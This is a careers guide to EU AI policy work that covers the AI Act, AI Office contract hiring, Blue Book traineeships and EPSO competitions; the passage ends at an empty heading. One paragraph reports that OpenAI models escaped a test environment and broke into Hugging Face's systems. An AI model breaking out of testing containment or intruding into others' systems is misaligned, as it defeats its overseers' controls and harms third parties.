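# Blue Book traineeships, EPSO competitions and MEP assistant posts as routes into EU AI policy

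## Where is AI policy made in the EU institutions, and how are its staff hired?

The AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence, has been in force since August 2024 and applies in stages. It covers companies anywhere in the world that put AI on the EU market. People who want to work on it from inside the EU institutions usually consider three routes. The European Commission runs a paid five-month traineeship called the Blue Book traineeship, the European Personnel Selection Office (EPSO) holds competitions for permanent posts, and each Member of the European Parliament (MEP) chooses assistants, whom the Parliament then employs. AI specialists have a fourth option, a fixed-term contract with the Commission's AI Office, which is worth knowing about before choosing a route if they care mainly about the AI Act.

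### Who does what with the AI Act

The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and, in some fields, enforces them. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, then amend the proposal until they agree on one text. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the Parliament's researchers updated in October 2026, the Council and the Parliament added the chapter on general-purpose AI models, the kind of model behind ChatGPT or Gemini. That chapter is the part of the law that matters most to people worried about advanced AI.

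The Commission, the Parliament and the Council have already changed the AI Act once, through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reached a deal in May 2026. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that they postponed some obligations because the standards and support companies need to comply were not ready. The omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

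Bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025. The duties of general-purpose model providers have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The rules for high-risk systems were also due to start on 2 August 2026, but now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses, such as software that sorts job applications, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. A new ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026.

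The Commission does most of the remaining work. Its staff write guidelines, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page links to those on prohibited practices and on what counts as an AI system. They also supervise the companies that build AI models. Alina Maria Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, writes that the AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request access to frontier models, and that a company that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Risto Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays a report from November that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. The same month, the Commission published a draft template for comment, covering the fundamental-rights assessments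 that some users of high-risk systems must carry out from December 2027.

Bodies outside the EU institutions write the technical standards for AI. The Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write those for high-risk AI. Under the law, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the matching requirement. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026. The Commission has not requested a standard for general-purpose models and instead points companies to a voluntary Code of Practice.

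The Parliament and the Council have less to do with the Act day to day, but both are still involved. MEPs question the Commission about enforcement, and some have proposed adding liability rules to the Act. National governments send representatives to the AI Board, which coordinates the authorities that apply the Act in each country.

### Five ways of being on the inside

EU institutions employ people on very different terms, and the terms decide how a person gets in and how long they can stay.

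| Category | Terms | Usual way in |
|---|---|---|
| Official | Permanent civil servant | An EPSO competition, then recruitment by an institution from the list of people who passed |
| Temporary agent | Contract to fill a vacant post for a set time or to do highly specialised work | Selection for a particular post |
| Contract agent | Contract, normally for six years at most | Registration in CAST, EPSO's standing procedure for contract agents, then selection by a department |
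| Blue Book trainee | Five months at the Commission, starting in March or October | Application to the traineeship scheme |
| Accredited parliamentary assistant | Contract with the Parliament to work for an MEP | The MEP's own choice |

For AI work, the most important distinction is between officials and contract agents. In a July 2026 call for a legal officer in the AI Office, the European Commission (2026) offers a first contract of one year, renewable up to a maximum of six years. Contract agents in the AI Office cannot get indefinite contracts, unlike those in some other places, such as the Commission's delegations abroad. Someone who joins the AI Office as a contract agent and wants to spend their whole career in the Commission will therefore eventually need to pass a competition or find another kind of post.

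### How the AI Office hires

The AI Office is part of DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital department. (A DG, or Directorate-General, is roughly a ministry.) The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists six units. Two of them, "AI Regulation and Compliance" and "AI Safety", do most of the enforcement work, while several others promote AI.

The AI Office opened calls for technology specialists and administrative assistants in March 2024, and for legal and policy officers in December 2024. The December call, the European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024), required at least three years' experience in EU digital legislation or policy. In 2025 there was at least one support post, in the AI Safety unit, described in the European Commission's *Administrative Agent* (2025). The largest recent call, the European Commission's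 *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), closed on 8 September 2026. It lists an estimated total of about 40 contract-agent jobs over 2027, for technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals. All of them depend on the 2027 budget, and the Commission reserves the right to postpone or cancel.

None of those four profiles is for policy officers, a change from December 2024 that puts generalists at a disadvantage. The technology profile is broader than its name suggests. The Commission is looking for machine-learning engineers and people who test models for dangerous behaviour, but also for social scientists who study the effects of AI, forecasters, and experts on risks such as loss of control or biological weapons. It sets no minimum years of experience for this profile, while lawyers need two years of relevant experience with a master's degree or three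 with a bachelor's.

Candidates must both register in the CAST database under a suitable profile and fill in the form for the particular call. When a job comes up, the unit searches the forms for the best matches and may invite those people to a computer-based multiple-choice test, an interview, or both. Neither an invitation nor a pass guarantees a job. Before the first call, the anonymous *Current paths to impact in EU AI Policy (Feb ’24)* (2024) correctly guessed that most hires would come through this database, and advised readers to apply for other Commission jobs early so that they would already have taken the test. That advice matters less now, because candidates only need to be registered when they apply.

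Specialist hiring largely bypasses the three better-known routes for people who come from outside. None of these calls requires a past traineeship, a place on a competition's reserve list or time in the Parliament. But a good part of the office's staff did not come through the calls. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Why work at the EU AI Office?* (2024) gave the new office's planned size as 140, of whom 60 were already working for the Commission, and permanent officials normally enter the Commission by competition. The experience requirements also send younger candidates back to the other routes. An MEP's office is a sensible place to gain the three years' experience in EU digital policy that the 2024 policy officer posts required. It would help less with the 2026 legal posts, for which the Commission wants hands-on compliance experience, either in a public authority or for regulated companies.

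### Why the office struggled to fill its posts

In autumn 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gave three main reasons for the office's slow growth. The first was pay. Recent adverts offered the equivalent of $55,000 to $120,000 a year, lightly taxed, which is good pay for most jobs in Europe but far below what frontier AI companies offer. The second was that hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The third was nationality, because staff must be EU citizens and there was pressure to keep a balance among the 27 member countries. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, thought this pressure was an implicit political wish, not a hard rule. The 2026 call for legal officers supports his view. In it, the European Commission encourages applicants from 14 under-represented countries, including Germany, Poland and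 the Netherlands, but promises to recruit on merit and reserves no post for any nationality.

The AI Office compared poorly with the UK's AI Security Institute, which had around 250 staff by August 2025, could hire most nationalities for many technical roles, and could pay more than the normal civil service rate. At least two people had left the AI Office for the institute that year.

The two senior vacancies that Transformer singled out have since been filled. Matthieu Delescluse became head of the AI Safety unit in December 2025. According to Luca Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, the post had been empty since the office opened. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the job went to Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor of verification and control (University of Oxford, *Alessandro Abate appointed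 Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*).

The AI Office has grown more slowly than planned. In autumn 2025 it had just over 125 staff and planned to add 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160. In 2026 the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told an MEP that it had more than 140, over 40 of them in the safety unit, according to Ana Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. When enforcement began in August, AsiaOne's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that another 38 were due to join. It is unclear how far these overlap with the 40 jobs planned for 2027. The German MEP Axel Voss had argued that the safety and compliance units alone needed at least 200 staff.

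The causes look much the same as before. As usual for contract staff, the 2026 jobs start with a one-year contract and are subject to the citizenship rule. A candidate who applied in September 2026 was applying for a job in 2027.

### What advisers say about working for the EU

Career advisers concerned with AI safety have written far more about Washington than about Brussels, but the best known, the charity 80,000 Hours, does include the AI Office on its job board. The entry, *European Union, AI Office*, appears among employers with roles that "could be particularly promising for helping AGI go well". AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can do. The entry does not explain how to get a job at the office.

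In a condensed 2023 review of AI governance, 80,000 Hours expected the US federal government to be the most significant player for the foreseeable future, and mentioned the EU alongside Britain and China as places that might also offer opportunities. Its review *AI policy in the US government* carries the rating "Recommended", but 80,000 Hours has no rating for the Blue Book traineeship, the EPSO competitions or the assistants' posts. Europeans have had to adapt the American advice. *AI policy careers in the EU* is a 2019 adaptation informed by conversations with people in the institutions.

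Advisers who write about Brussels are more enthusiastic. *Current paths to impact* called the AI Office the largest opportunity in EU AI policy. *Why work at the EU AI Office?* stressed that its staff, unlike those of the British and American safety institutes, can force a company to correct a model or withdraw it from the market. This power was still only planned in 2024 and has been in force since August 2026. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, runs the website that published the article, so some enthusiasm is to be expected. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* tagged the safety unit's 2026 jobs as offering both direct high impact and useful experience.

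The general argument for EU work starts from the "Brussels effect", in which companies often find it simpler to follow EU rules everywhere than to run two versions of a product, and other governments copy the rules. Ministers and MEPs also rarely settle technical details, so a fairly junior member of staff may have a large say in, for instance, which tests a model must undergo. Supporters add that few people in the institutions have a strong interest in catastrophic risk, so each one who joins is likely to fill a post that would otherwise go to someone with other priorities. They concede that most Commission jobs carry little influence of this sort. Influence depends more on the unit than on rank, and outsiders find it hard to tell which units matter.

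However, sceptics point out that the leading AI companies are not European, and that the EU has almost no say over military or intelligence projects, where the most dangerous systems might appear. If very powerful AI arrives within a few years, slow legislation may come too late to shape it. Rules that constrain American companies more than Chinese ones could also give the Chinese companies an advantage. Policy work can also do harm by making safety a partisan issue or by persuading governments that they are in a race.

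Events since the Act passed give some support to both sides. By September 2025, 27 companies had signed the Code of Practice, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and Transformer reported that developers were interested in using it as a baseline worldwide, roughly as the Brussels effect would predict. But *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites the *New York Times*'s verdict that the Act has gone from a blueprint to a cautionary tale. When OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, it was doubtful whether the Act applied, because it generally exempts testing before release. On this evidence, the sceptics' strongest point seems to be that laws may not apply when the danger arises. This is also a reason to want capable people in the Commission, because its staff will have to decide how to handle the next case.

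Many readers cannot choose between Brussels and Washington because of their citizenship. Most US federal jobs require American citizenship, as 80,000 Hours notes, and the Commission's AI Office requires citizenship of an EU country.

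## How does the Blue Book traineeship work, and what does it lead to?

The Commission has run the Blue Book traineeship since 1960. A trainee spends five months in one unit, usually in Brussels. Most trainees go to the Commission's departments, its executive agencies or the commissioners' private offices (cabinets), but the University of Almería also lists hosts such as the border agency Frontex. The Commission rewrote the rules in July 2026 and has changed how candidates find a post since the best-known guides came out, so much of the older advice is now wrong.

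### Who can apply

The *Commission Decision of 16 July 2026* (European Commission, 2026) sets the current rules, which first apply to the session starting in March 2027. University graduates must have completed a degree of at least three years and have the certificate before the application deadline. A student who graduates in June therefore cannot apply in March for a traineeship that starts in October. EU citizens must have an advanced level (C1) in English, French or German and an upper-intermediate level (B2) in a second official EU language. There is no upper age limit.

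Vocational graduates can now apply too, with lower language requirements (B2 and A2). The European Commission offers them up to 100 places, in fields such as IT, finance, logistics and event management (*Commission adopts new inclusive traineeship rules*, 2026), so this route will probably matter little for AI policy.

Citizens of EU candidate countries may apply on the same form. Other non-EU citizens are accepted only in exceptional cases, and any department can close its posts to all non-EU citizens. Two people who won places in 2026 list about twenty departments and agencies that accept non-EU trainees. Their list does not include DG CONNECT, which contains the AI Office.

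Finally, applicants must not have worked in an EU institution, body or agency for more than six weeks (42 calendar days). Under the European Commission's *Eligibility criteria*, almost all such work counts towards the limit, including unpaid and part-time work, temping through an agency, and time in an MEP's office. Separate short periods are added together.

This rule largely determines the order in which a person can take the three routes. Someone who does the Blue Book traineeship first can still work for an MEP or enter a competition afterwards, but someone who has spent two months as an MEP's assistant can never do the Blue Book. The limit covers all work before the traineeship starts, so an applicant who takes a job in the Parliament while waiting for an answer may lose the place. A person can also do only one traineeship of more than six weeks across the Commission, the Parliament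 and the Council, including traineeships with MEPs, according to *EAs interested in EU policy*, a guide that EU Policy Careers posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023.

### From the form to the pool

The first application is tedious but requires no motivation letter. Candidates enter their degrees, languages, jobs and time abroad in an online form and attach proof of everything in a single PDF. They cannot correct the application after the deadline, and even a small error, such as a graduation date that differs from the one on the diploma, can disqualify them. Neither living in a country nor an Erasmus exchange counts as proof of knowing its language. At least one dispute over an eligibility check has reached the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU bodies (European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission conducted the eligibility check of an application* (2026)).

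An automated system then scores the forms. The instructions reproduced in *How to apply* (2026), from EfVET, an association of vocational training providers, mention points for education, languages, work experience, an international profile and a rare field of study. EfVET's report on a Commission webinar, *European Commission opens Blue Book traineeships to VET graduates*, gives exact weights for the vocational strand: 45% for education, 20% each for languages and professional experience, 10% for skills in high demand and 5% for other criteria. For university graduates, the weights are known only from hearsay. The 2023 guide repeats claims that education brought about half of all points and that a master's degree was close to necessary for applicants from the most competitive countries. It also suggests that most degrees outside politics, law and economics counted as rare, which would help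 a computer scientist who wants to move into policy.

Candidates compete mainly with their compatriots at this stage. The European Commission's *Process overview* explains that "national guiding rates" keep a geographical balance among EU citizens, while all non-EU citizens share one quota. Three verifiers check the documents of the best scorers in each group, and those who pass enter the Virtual Blue Book database. Scores no longer count after that, and everyone in the database sees the same list of posts.

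### Choosing a post

Candidates can view the posts for some days before they can apply. Three application rounds follow, and in each a candidate may apply for one post, with a cover letter written for it. A short general statement of motivation goes with all three applications. Units may interview candidates informally and can choose someone at any time, without waiting for the later rounds. The European Commission warns that only a written offer from the Traineeships Office is binding, whatever a unit tells a candidate. Each candidate gets only one offer, and refusing it ends their chances for that session.

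For somebody who wants to work on AI, the main benefit is seeing which units have a post, and what the work is, before using up an application. DG CONNECT offered between 20 and 26 posts in each of three recent sessions, but the two 2026 trainees wrote that the AI Office had not taken any trainees so far. If that still holds, the closest alternatives are other units of DG CONNECT, the Commission's IT department, the research department (which published a strategy for AI in science), and the cabinet of the responsible commissioner. Cabinets are popular, and many choose only trainees of the commissioner's nationality.

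According to the 2023 guide, the unit is perhaps the most important factor in how a traineeship turns out. Some units give trainees real work, while others hardly notice them. Most trainees who stay on find a job close to where they were placed. The guide advised talking to a unit's former trainees before applying, which is still good advice.

The guide's advice on lobbying needs more adjustment. Before units published their posts, candidates commonly wrote to heads of unit and asked to be picked, often successfully. By 2023 candidates could see the posts but had to send all three applications within a single week, and the guide already described the value of a direct email as uncertain. Under the present system there is little point in writing to a unit that has no post on the list, or in writing before preselection, because units can choose only from the database. A short email is more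 useful in the days between the publication of the list and the first round. It can help again after the third round, when a unit that received no applications or found nobody suitable may search the database itself and approach people who never applied to it. This late phase is closed to non-EU citizens.

Candidates can also see how many people have applied for each post. The 2026 trainees recommend waiting until the last hours of a round and then avoiding posts with many applicants. This has some risk because a post disappears from the list once it reaches its maximum number of applications or the unit has made its choice. An applicant with a strong profile for a rare AI post should probably use the first round to apply for it.

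### Dates and pay

The table combines two versions of the European Commission's *Calendar*.

| Session | Applications | Preselection | Selection | Traineeship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | 16 March to 7 April 2026 | April to May | June to July | 1 October 2026 to 28 February 2027 |
| March 2027 | 22 July to 4 September 2026 | September to October | November to December | 1 March to 31 July 2027 |
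| October 2027 | 15 February to 12 March 2027 | April to May | June to July | 1 October 2027 to 29 February 2028 |

In December 2026, units are choosing their trainees for March, and a new applicant can start in October 2027 at the earliest. Applications close at 10:00 Brussels time. The dates can change. The 2023 guide listed January as the month to apply for an October start, and an earlier version of the European Commission's *Calendar* showed the summer 2026 window opening and closing a week earlier than it did.

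The European Commission's *Programme essentials* gives the grant as €1,538.16 a month. The new rules set it at a quarter of the basic salary at the lowest step of AD5, the entry grade for graduate administrators, so it rises when salaries do. For the March 2027 session, the Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Blue Book 2027* (2026) gives €1,572 for trainees in Luxembourg. Trainees in Brussels should get the same, because the cost-of-living adjustment applies only outside these two cities.

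If the budget allows, trainees also get €275 for travel and, where no other support exists, 5% of the grant for meals and public transport. Trainees in Luxembourg can get another 20% for housing. A room in Brussels costs roughly €750 to €1,000 a month, so the grant is enough to live on, but the start is expensive. The European Commission's *Congratulations on your selection* tells trainees to find their own housing and expect a deposit of one or two months' rent, and the first payment comes only after four weeks of work.

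### The odds

The Commission reports around 36,000 applications a year for nearly 2,000 places, a success rate of about 5.5%. It also says the database holds about three candidates for every place. This means roughly one applicant in six gets through preselection, and one in three of those gets a traineeship.

An EU citizen's chances are probably better than average. In the 2023 guide's figures for 2019 to 2022, an average session had 11,215 applicants and 839 trainees, a success rate of 7.5%. More than a quarter of the applicants came from outside the EU, and only about 1% of them succeeded. Among the rest, the rate was almost 10%. It is not clear how many of today's 36,000 applications come from non-EU citizens, but the Czech ministry says the 2026 reform was partly meant to reduce the large number of applications from countries whose candidates had no realistic chance.

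Nationality made a large difference inside the EU too. Only 5.9% of Italian applicants became trainees, against 7.9% of Spaniards, 10.3% of French applicants, 12.3% of Germans and 18.3% of Poles. Estonians had the highest rate, at 31.6%, but that was six people out of 19. Under the quota, an Italian will probably need a better score than a Pole and may have to apply more than once. Applicants can reapply as often as they like, but they must submit a new form and all the documents each time.

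Once candidates are in the database, their choice of post affects their odds. According to counts that the 2026 trainees made over three sessions, the typical post had only one or two applications after the first round and three or four after the third, while the cabinet of the Commission's president attracted almost 50 each time. Candidates who mainly want to get inside the Commission can improve their odds a lot by choosing a less popular unit in budget or tax. Applying only for AI work gives up most of that advantage, so candidates set on AI have to decide beforehand whether five months on customs policy would be worth it.

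### After the five months

The traineeship gives no right to a job, though most trainees would like one. The 2023 guide cites an informal poll from its author's session in which over 80% wanted to stay at the Commission.

The most prestigious way to stay is the Junior Professionals Programme, which the Commission set up in 2018 to bring junior staff into the EU civil service. Participants move between departments and receive training. The programme now lasts three years, according to the European Commission's *Junior Professionals Programme (JPP)*. Trainees can apply if they have at most three years of professional experience and are working in a Commission department or an executive agency when the call closes. According to the European Commission's *Are all Blue Book trainees eligible to the Commission Junior Professionals Programme*, trainees in decentralised agencies such as Frontex are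 not eligible, which is a reason to check the host before accepting an offer.

The 2023 guide described a programme with 25 places for about 1,000 applicants (2.5%). About half of the applicants passed a multiple-choice test. Each department then put forward some of its own candidates, who had to present on a randomly drawn EU policy area to a panel. The numbers may have changed, but a trainee can't count on getting in.

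Contract posts are the more common way to stay. According to the 2023 guide, the great majority of temporary posts are never advertised publicly, so trainees hear of them from colleagues or get them because a head of unit already knows their work. Officially, though, only a unit with an open post may invite someone to the test for contract agents. Some departments invite all their trainees anyway, and candidates can ask about this before choosing a unit. Some trainees stay on as interim staff, employed by a temping agency to cover for people on leave. A contract can also make someone eligible for the competitions reserved for people already working in the institutions. Luck plays a large part, because a unit that wants to keep its trainee may have no budget to do so.

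Nobody seems to have counted how many trainees stay. The 2023 guide cited estimates of 5% to 20%. In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter put the figure at 10%, and someone familiar with Commission hiring replied that it was maybe 10% to 20%. These are impressions from people in Brussels, and they may all go back to the same few conversations. The person who replied also guessed, with low confidence, that more than 70% of Commission staff under 30 had started as Blue Book trainees. That can be true even if few trainees stay, since the Commission takes on far more trainees than it has junior jobs to fill, so the 70% figure is of little use for estimating a new trainee's chances.

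### How advisers rate it

Advisers in the effective altruism movement, many of whom work on AI risk, mostly recommend the traineeship to people early in their careers. The 2023 guide called it one of the main ways into EU policy. The two trainees of 2026 described it as almost mandatory for a permanent career in the Commission, though they admitted that they were hearing this from people who had stayed. They thought it might also offer chances to have an impact, but advised readers not to prioritise that at this stage. In *EU opportunities for early-career EAs* (2025), a nurse and public health student who had won a place was unsure that EU work was the best way to do good, but considered it a strong credential for someone without a better offer.

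There is less agreement about whether the traineeship suits people who already have some experience. The commenter who estimated 10% retention thought they usually had better options, because placement in a unit is a lottery and the process is rigid. The reply was that the traineeship is often the only way to hear of openings, and that a year or two of earlier work makes a job offer afterwards more likely. According to the same reply, people with technical, legal or economics degrees find it easier to stay than the many trainees who studied politics. However, people with more than three years of work experience are not eligible for the Junior Professionals Programme.

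The reply is convincing for most of the Commission, where vacancies are hard to see from outside. It is weaker for the AI Office, which advertises its contract posts publicly. An engineer who already qualifies for one of those posts would gain little from doing a five-month traineeship first. A lawyer who does not yet qualify would finish the traineeship still well short of the two or three years' experience the office asks for.

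## How do EPSO competitions work, and what are the odds of a permanent post?

The best candidates in an EPSO competition go on a reserve list, from which the EU institutions may recruit permanent officials. In 2026 EPSO opened its first general competition for graduates since 2019, and 174,727 people applied for 1,490 places on the list. Applications closed in March, and EPSO has given no date for the next general competition. Anyone starting now is limited to the smaller specialist competitions. One of these, for lawyers who know AI law, should open on 9 December 2026.

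### Who could apply

The graduate competition, EPSO/AD/427/26, is for administrator posts at grade AD5. Under EPSO's *Notice of open competition* (2026), candidates need EU citizenship and a degree of at least three years, but no work experience. Final-year students could apply if their university awarded the degree by 30 September 2026. Candidates with a non-EU degree also need a statement from a member country's authorities that it is equivalent to a national degree.

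The competition requires C1 in one of the 24 official languages and B2 in another, and neither has to be English, French or German. Candidates take the reasoning tests in their first language and everything else in their second. A Pole with decent but imperfect English can therefore use Polish for the test that counts most.

Pay is part of the attraction. *What do you need to know to pass EPSO?* (Heinz, 2026) put it at nearly €6,000 a month. The Blue Book grant is tied to this salary, and the March 2027 grant implies a figure of about €6,290.

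### The tests

| Test | Language | Length | Pass mark | Weight in preliminary score | Weight in final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal reasoning | First | 20 questions, 35 minutes | 10/20 | 40% | 35% |
| Numerical reasoning | First | 10 questions, 20 minutes | 10/20 together with abstract | None | None |
| Abstract reasoning | First | 10 questions, 10 minutes | 10/20 together with numerical | None | None |
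| EU knowledge | Second | 30 questions, 40 minutes | 15/30 | 30% | 25% |
| Digital skills | Second | 40 questions, 30 minutes | 20/40 | 30% | 25% |
| Essay on EU matters | Second | 40 minutes | 5/10 | None | 15% |

Candidates sit all of these online under remote supervision. Everything except the essay is multiple choice. The numerical and abstract tests have a combined pass mark, so a good numerical score can make up for a bad abstract one. Neither score affects the ranking of candidates who reach that mark.

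The digital skills test covers general digital literacy, such as finding information, creating content and staying safe online, so a machine-learning engineer probably has less of an advantage than you might expect from the name. For the EU knowledge test, EPSO will publish a list of sources about two months in advance. It also publishes the documents for the essay before the test, and marks the essay on writing skill rather than knowledge.

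Candidates must report a technical problem or a faulty question within three days, and they cannot ask for a review of a multiple-choice result.

### Why passing every test is far from enough

Each pass mark is only half of the available points, but candidates must also rank high enough to stay in the competition. EPSO combines the scores for verbal reasoning, EU knowledge and digital skills into a preliminary score, then marks the essays and checks the documents of only the highest-ranked candidates. In principle, it does this for at most 1.5 times the number of places, or 2,235 people, although ties can raise that number.

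Suppose a candidate gets 15 out of 20 in verbal reasoning, 21 out of 30 in EU knowledge and 30 out of 40 in digital skills. EPSO does not explain in the notice how it puts the three tests on one scale, but the weights make sense only if it first turns each score into a percentage of the maximum. On that assumption, the preliminary score is:

0.40 × 75 + 0.30 × 70 + 0.30 × 75 = 73.5 out of 100

Someone who only just passes each test gets 50, so this candidate has passed comfortably. But if even a quarter of the applicants pass all the multiple-choice tests, that will be about 43,700 people, and only the top 5% will have their essays marked. A score of 73.5 could easily be too low. If the cut-off were 85, for example, even a perfect verbal score would only raise the candidate's total to 83.5.

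Candidates who get past this point have much better odds, as about two in three will make the list. With 8 out of 10 for the essay, the same candidate would have a final score of 74.5. Each essay mark is worth 1.5 points, nearly as much as a verbal question (1.75), so a good essay can still lift a candidate above others with similar earlier scores.

In the preliminary score, each verbal reasoning question is worth 2 points, each EU knowledge question 1 and each digital skills question 0.75, so practice is most useful for verbal reasoning. Current candidates have already taken that test, so 40% of their preliminary score is fixed.

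### Dates, and when the next one might come

EPSO first planned to hold all the tests together, but on 30 June 2026 its *Notice amending the notice of open competition* (2026) split them into two parts because of the "unprecedented number of candidates". The reasoning tests took place from 9 to 13 November, according to the schedule in EconoTimes' *Spain Challenges Commission Hiring Measures; Italy Makes Up 45.4% of EPSO Applicants* (2026). Candidates who pass will take the other tests in 2027, on dates EPSO has yet to announce. No pass rates from November seem to be public yet.

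The change helps candidates in one way, because they will now learn their reasoning results before preparing for the rest, rather than at the end as originally planned. *EPSO's AD5 Dilemma* (2026), by EU Training, a company that sells preparation courses, had also discussed letting only the top-ranked candidates go on to the later tests. It described this option as the best way to control numbers, but one that would make EU knowledge count for less. EPSO kept a simple pass mark, so there is no limit on how many people can sit the second part.

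EPSO held nine similar graduate competitions between 2010 and 2019, or almost one a year (EPSO, 2026). A seven-year gap followed. According to Heinz, EPSO said it needed to update old IT systems and fix problems with the testing platform. EPSO's *Upcoming opportunities* (2026), last updated in September, includes no general graduate competition in the plan for 2027. Another one soon seems unlikely, since a list of 1,490 people is still to come.

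### The odds

The final count in EPSO's *AD5 Graduates* (2026) makes the first steps easy to calculate. It is much less certain how many people on the list will get a job. Estimates include a third of the list, about 750 people, and about 1,200 people.

| Outcome | People | Share of applicants | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPSO marks the essay | 2,235 | 1.28% | 1 in 78 |
| Place on the reserve list | 1,490 | 0.85% | 1 in 117 |
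| Job, on the highest estimate | 1,200 | 0.69% | 1 in 146 |
| Job, on the middle estimate | 750 | 0.43% | 1 in 233 |
| Job, if a third of the list find one | 497 | 0.28% | 1 in 352 |

These odds are low, but slightly better than in the previous competition in 2019, when 22,644 people competed for 147 places, a success rate of 0.65%. The number of applicants has since grown almost eightfold and the number of places tenfold.

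The odds are still far worse than people expected when they applied. In February, Euronews (2026) forecast a success rate of 3%, and another forecast was 5%. The 3% figure fits the roughly 50,000 applicants then expected. The actual number of applicants was more than three times the previous record of about 51,000, set in 2010.

Chances also differ widely between candidates. Applying was free, so many people probably applied without serious plans to prepare. But about 10% of applicants, more than 17,000 people, already work for the EU institutions. They could fill the list eleven times over, and many of them will know EU procedures from their daily work. A well-prepared outsider probably has a better chance than the 0.85% average, but it is hard to say by how much.

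### From the list to a job

EPSO gives the institutions the list in alphabetical order, so it does not show how candidates ranked. A place on the list does not entitle a candidate to a job. Each institution makes its own hiring decisions, and a candidate needs a unit that has a vacancy and wants to hire them, so contacts from a traineeship or a contract probably help here too.

The typical duties in the notice range from drafting and enforcing laws to managing budgets, and the list covers all policy areas. Someone who passes may therefore get an offer from the agriculture department long before the AI Office has a suitable post. Accepting it may make sense because officials can move later, but starting elsewhere adds time to a process that will already have taken well over a year.

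Nationality also matters at this stage. Unlike in the Blue Book preselection, it plays no part in the scoring. But in November 2025 the Commission adopted a decision on nationalities that it considers under-represented among its staff. According to EconoTimes, the decision allows three kinds of measure:

- interviewing a suitable candidate from an under-represented country
- preferring such a candidate when the merits are substantially equal
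- setting indicative recruitment targets

The Commission is not allowed to reserve posts for any nationality. In January 2026, Spain nevertheless asked the EU's General Court to annul the provisions behind these measures, arguing that they violate the principles of equality and merit (Case T-28/26). The court had not ruled by November.

The graduate competition makes the dispute more pressing, because 79,343 of the applicants, or 45.4%, are Italian. Germany has a larger population but only 11,699 applicants. Euronews' *EPSO* (2026) described this imbalance as a clash with the Commission's hiring rules, but those rules apply only once the reserve list exists, and nobody knows yet who will be on it. Euronews' *Why are Northern Europeans snubbing EPSO and the EU institutions?* (2026) pointed to competition from stronger national labour markets. It counted Finns among the uninterested, which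 is doubtful because Finland had almost as many applicants as the Netherlands, with less than a third of the population.

The July call for AI Office lawyers listed 14 under-represented countries: Austria, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia and Sweden. The number may have changed since then, as EconoTimes' *Italy Supplies 45.4% of Applicants to EU Graduate Competition* (2026) mentions gaps for 15 nationalities. The 14 countries have over 40% of the EU's population but supplied about 20% of the applicants to the graduate competition. If their candidates do as well as everyone else, they will take roughly 290 of the 1,490 places. A Dane or a Pole who makes the list could then be in demand, while an Italian will compete with hundreds of other Italians. If Spain wins its case, much of this advantage may disappear.

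### Specialist competitions

EPSO also holds competitions for people with particular expertise, usually at higher grades. Three from 2026 are relevant to AI:

| Competition | Relevant field | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| EPSO/AD/429/26, grade AD7 | Data science | 6 May to 10 June 2026 |
| EPSO/AD/430/26, grade AD8 | Artificial intelligence | 8 September to 13 October 2026 |
| EPSO/AD/433/26, grade AD7 | Artificial intelligence law | 9 December 2026 to 20 January 2027 (to be confirmed) |

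The lawyers' competition is the most relevant of the three because it is the only one still to open and its subject is close to the work that the AI Office's legal officers do on temporary contracts. EPSO has not yet published the conditions, but the competition will probably require professional experience. EPSO also plans a law competition for February 2027, in four fields it has not named.

If EPSO uses the same general rules as in the AD5 notice, it will count work experience only if it was paid and came after the required degree. A paid traineeship can count, and so can up to three years of a completed doctorate. When more than half but no more than three quarters of a job was relevant, EPSO counts 75% of the time. A lawyer who worked at a firm for four years and spent 60% of that time on relevant work would therefore have three years of experience. EPSO wants to see a detailed description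 of applicants' duties, so they should ask their employers for one early.

For engineers, the AD8 competition was the obvious choice. The Dutch foreign ministry's *ICT selectieprocedure (AD8) voor AI en cybersecurity experts bij de EU* (2026) describes reasoning tests, a multiple-choice test on the candidate's field and a written test. The ministry also offers Dutch candidates tips and practice material, and candidates from other countries could ask whether their governments do the same. EPSO's *Apply for the ICT competition (AD8)* (2026) features an employee of the Commission's IT department, so some of the jobs may involve building AI systems for the institutions rather than regulating companies' systems.

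In EPSO's *Notice of open competition* (2026) for ICT experts, 184 of the 782 places were for data science. EPSO plans another ICT competition for November 2027, but it is for assistants, who do support work. Engineers who missed both 2026 competitions may do better with the AI Office's own contract posts.

### Internal competitions

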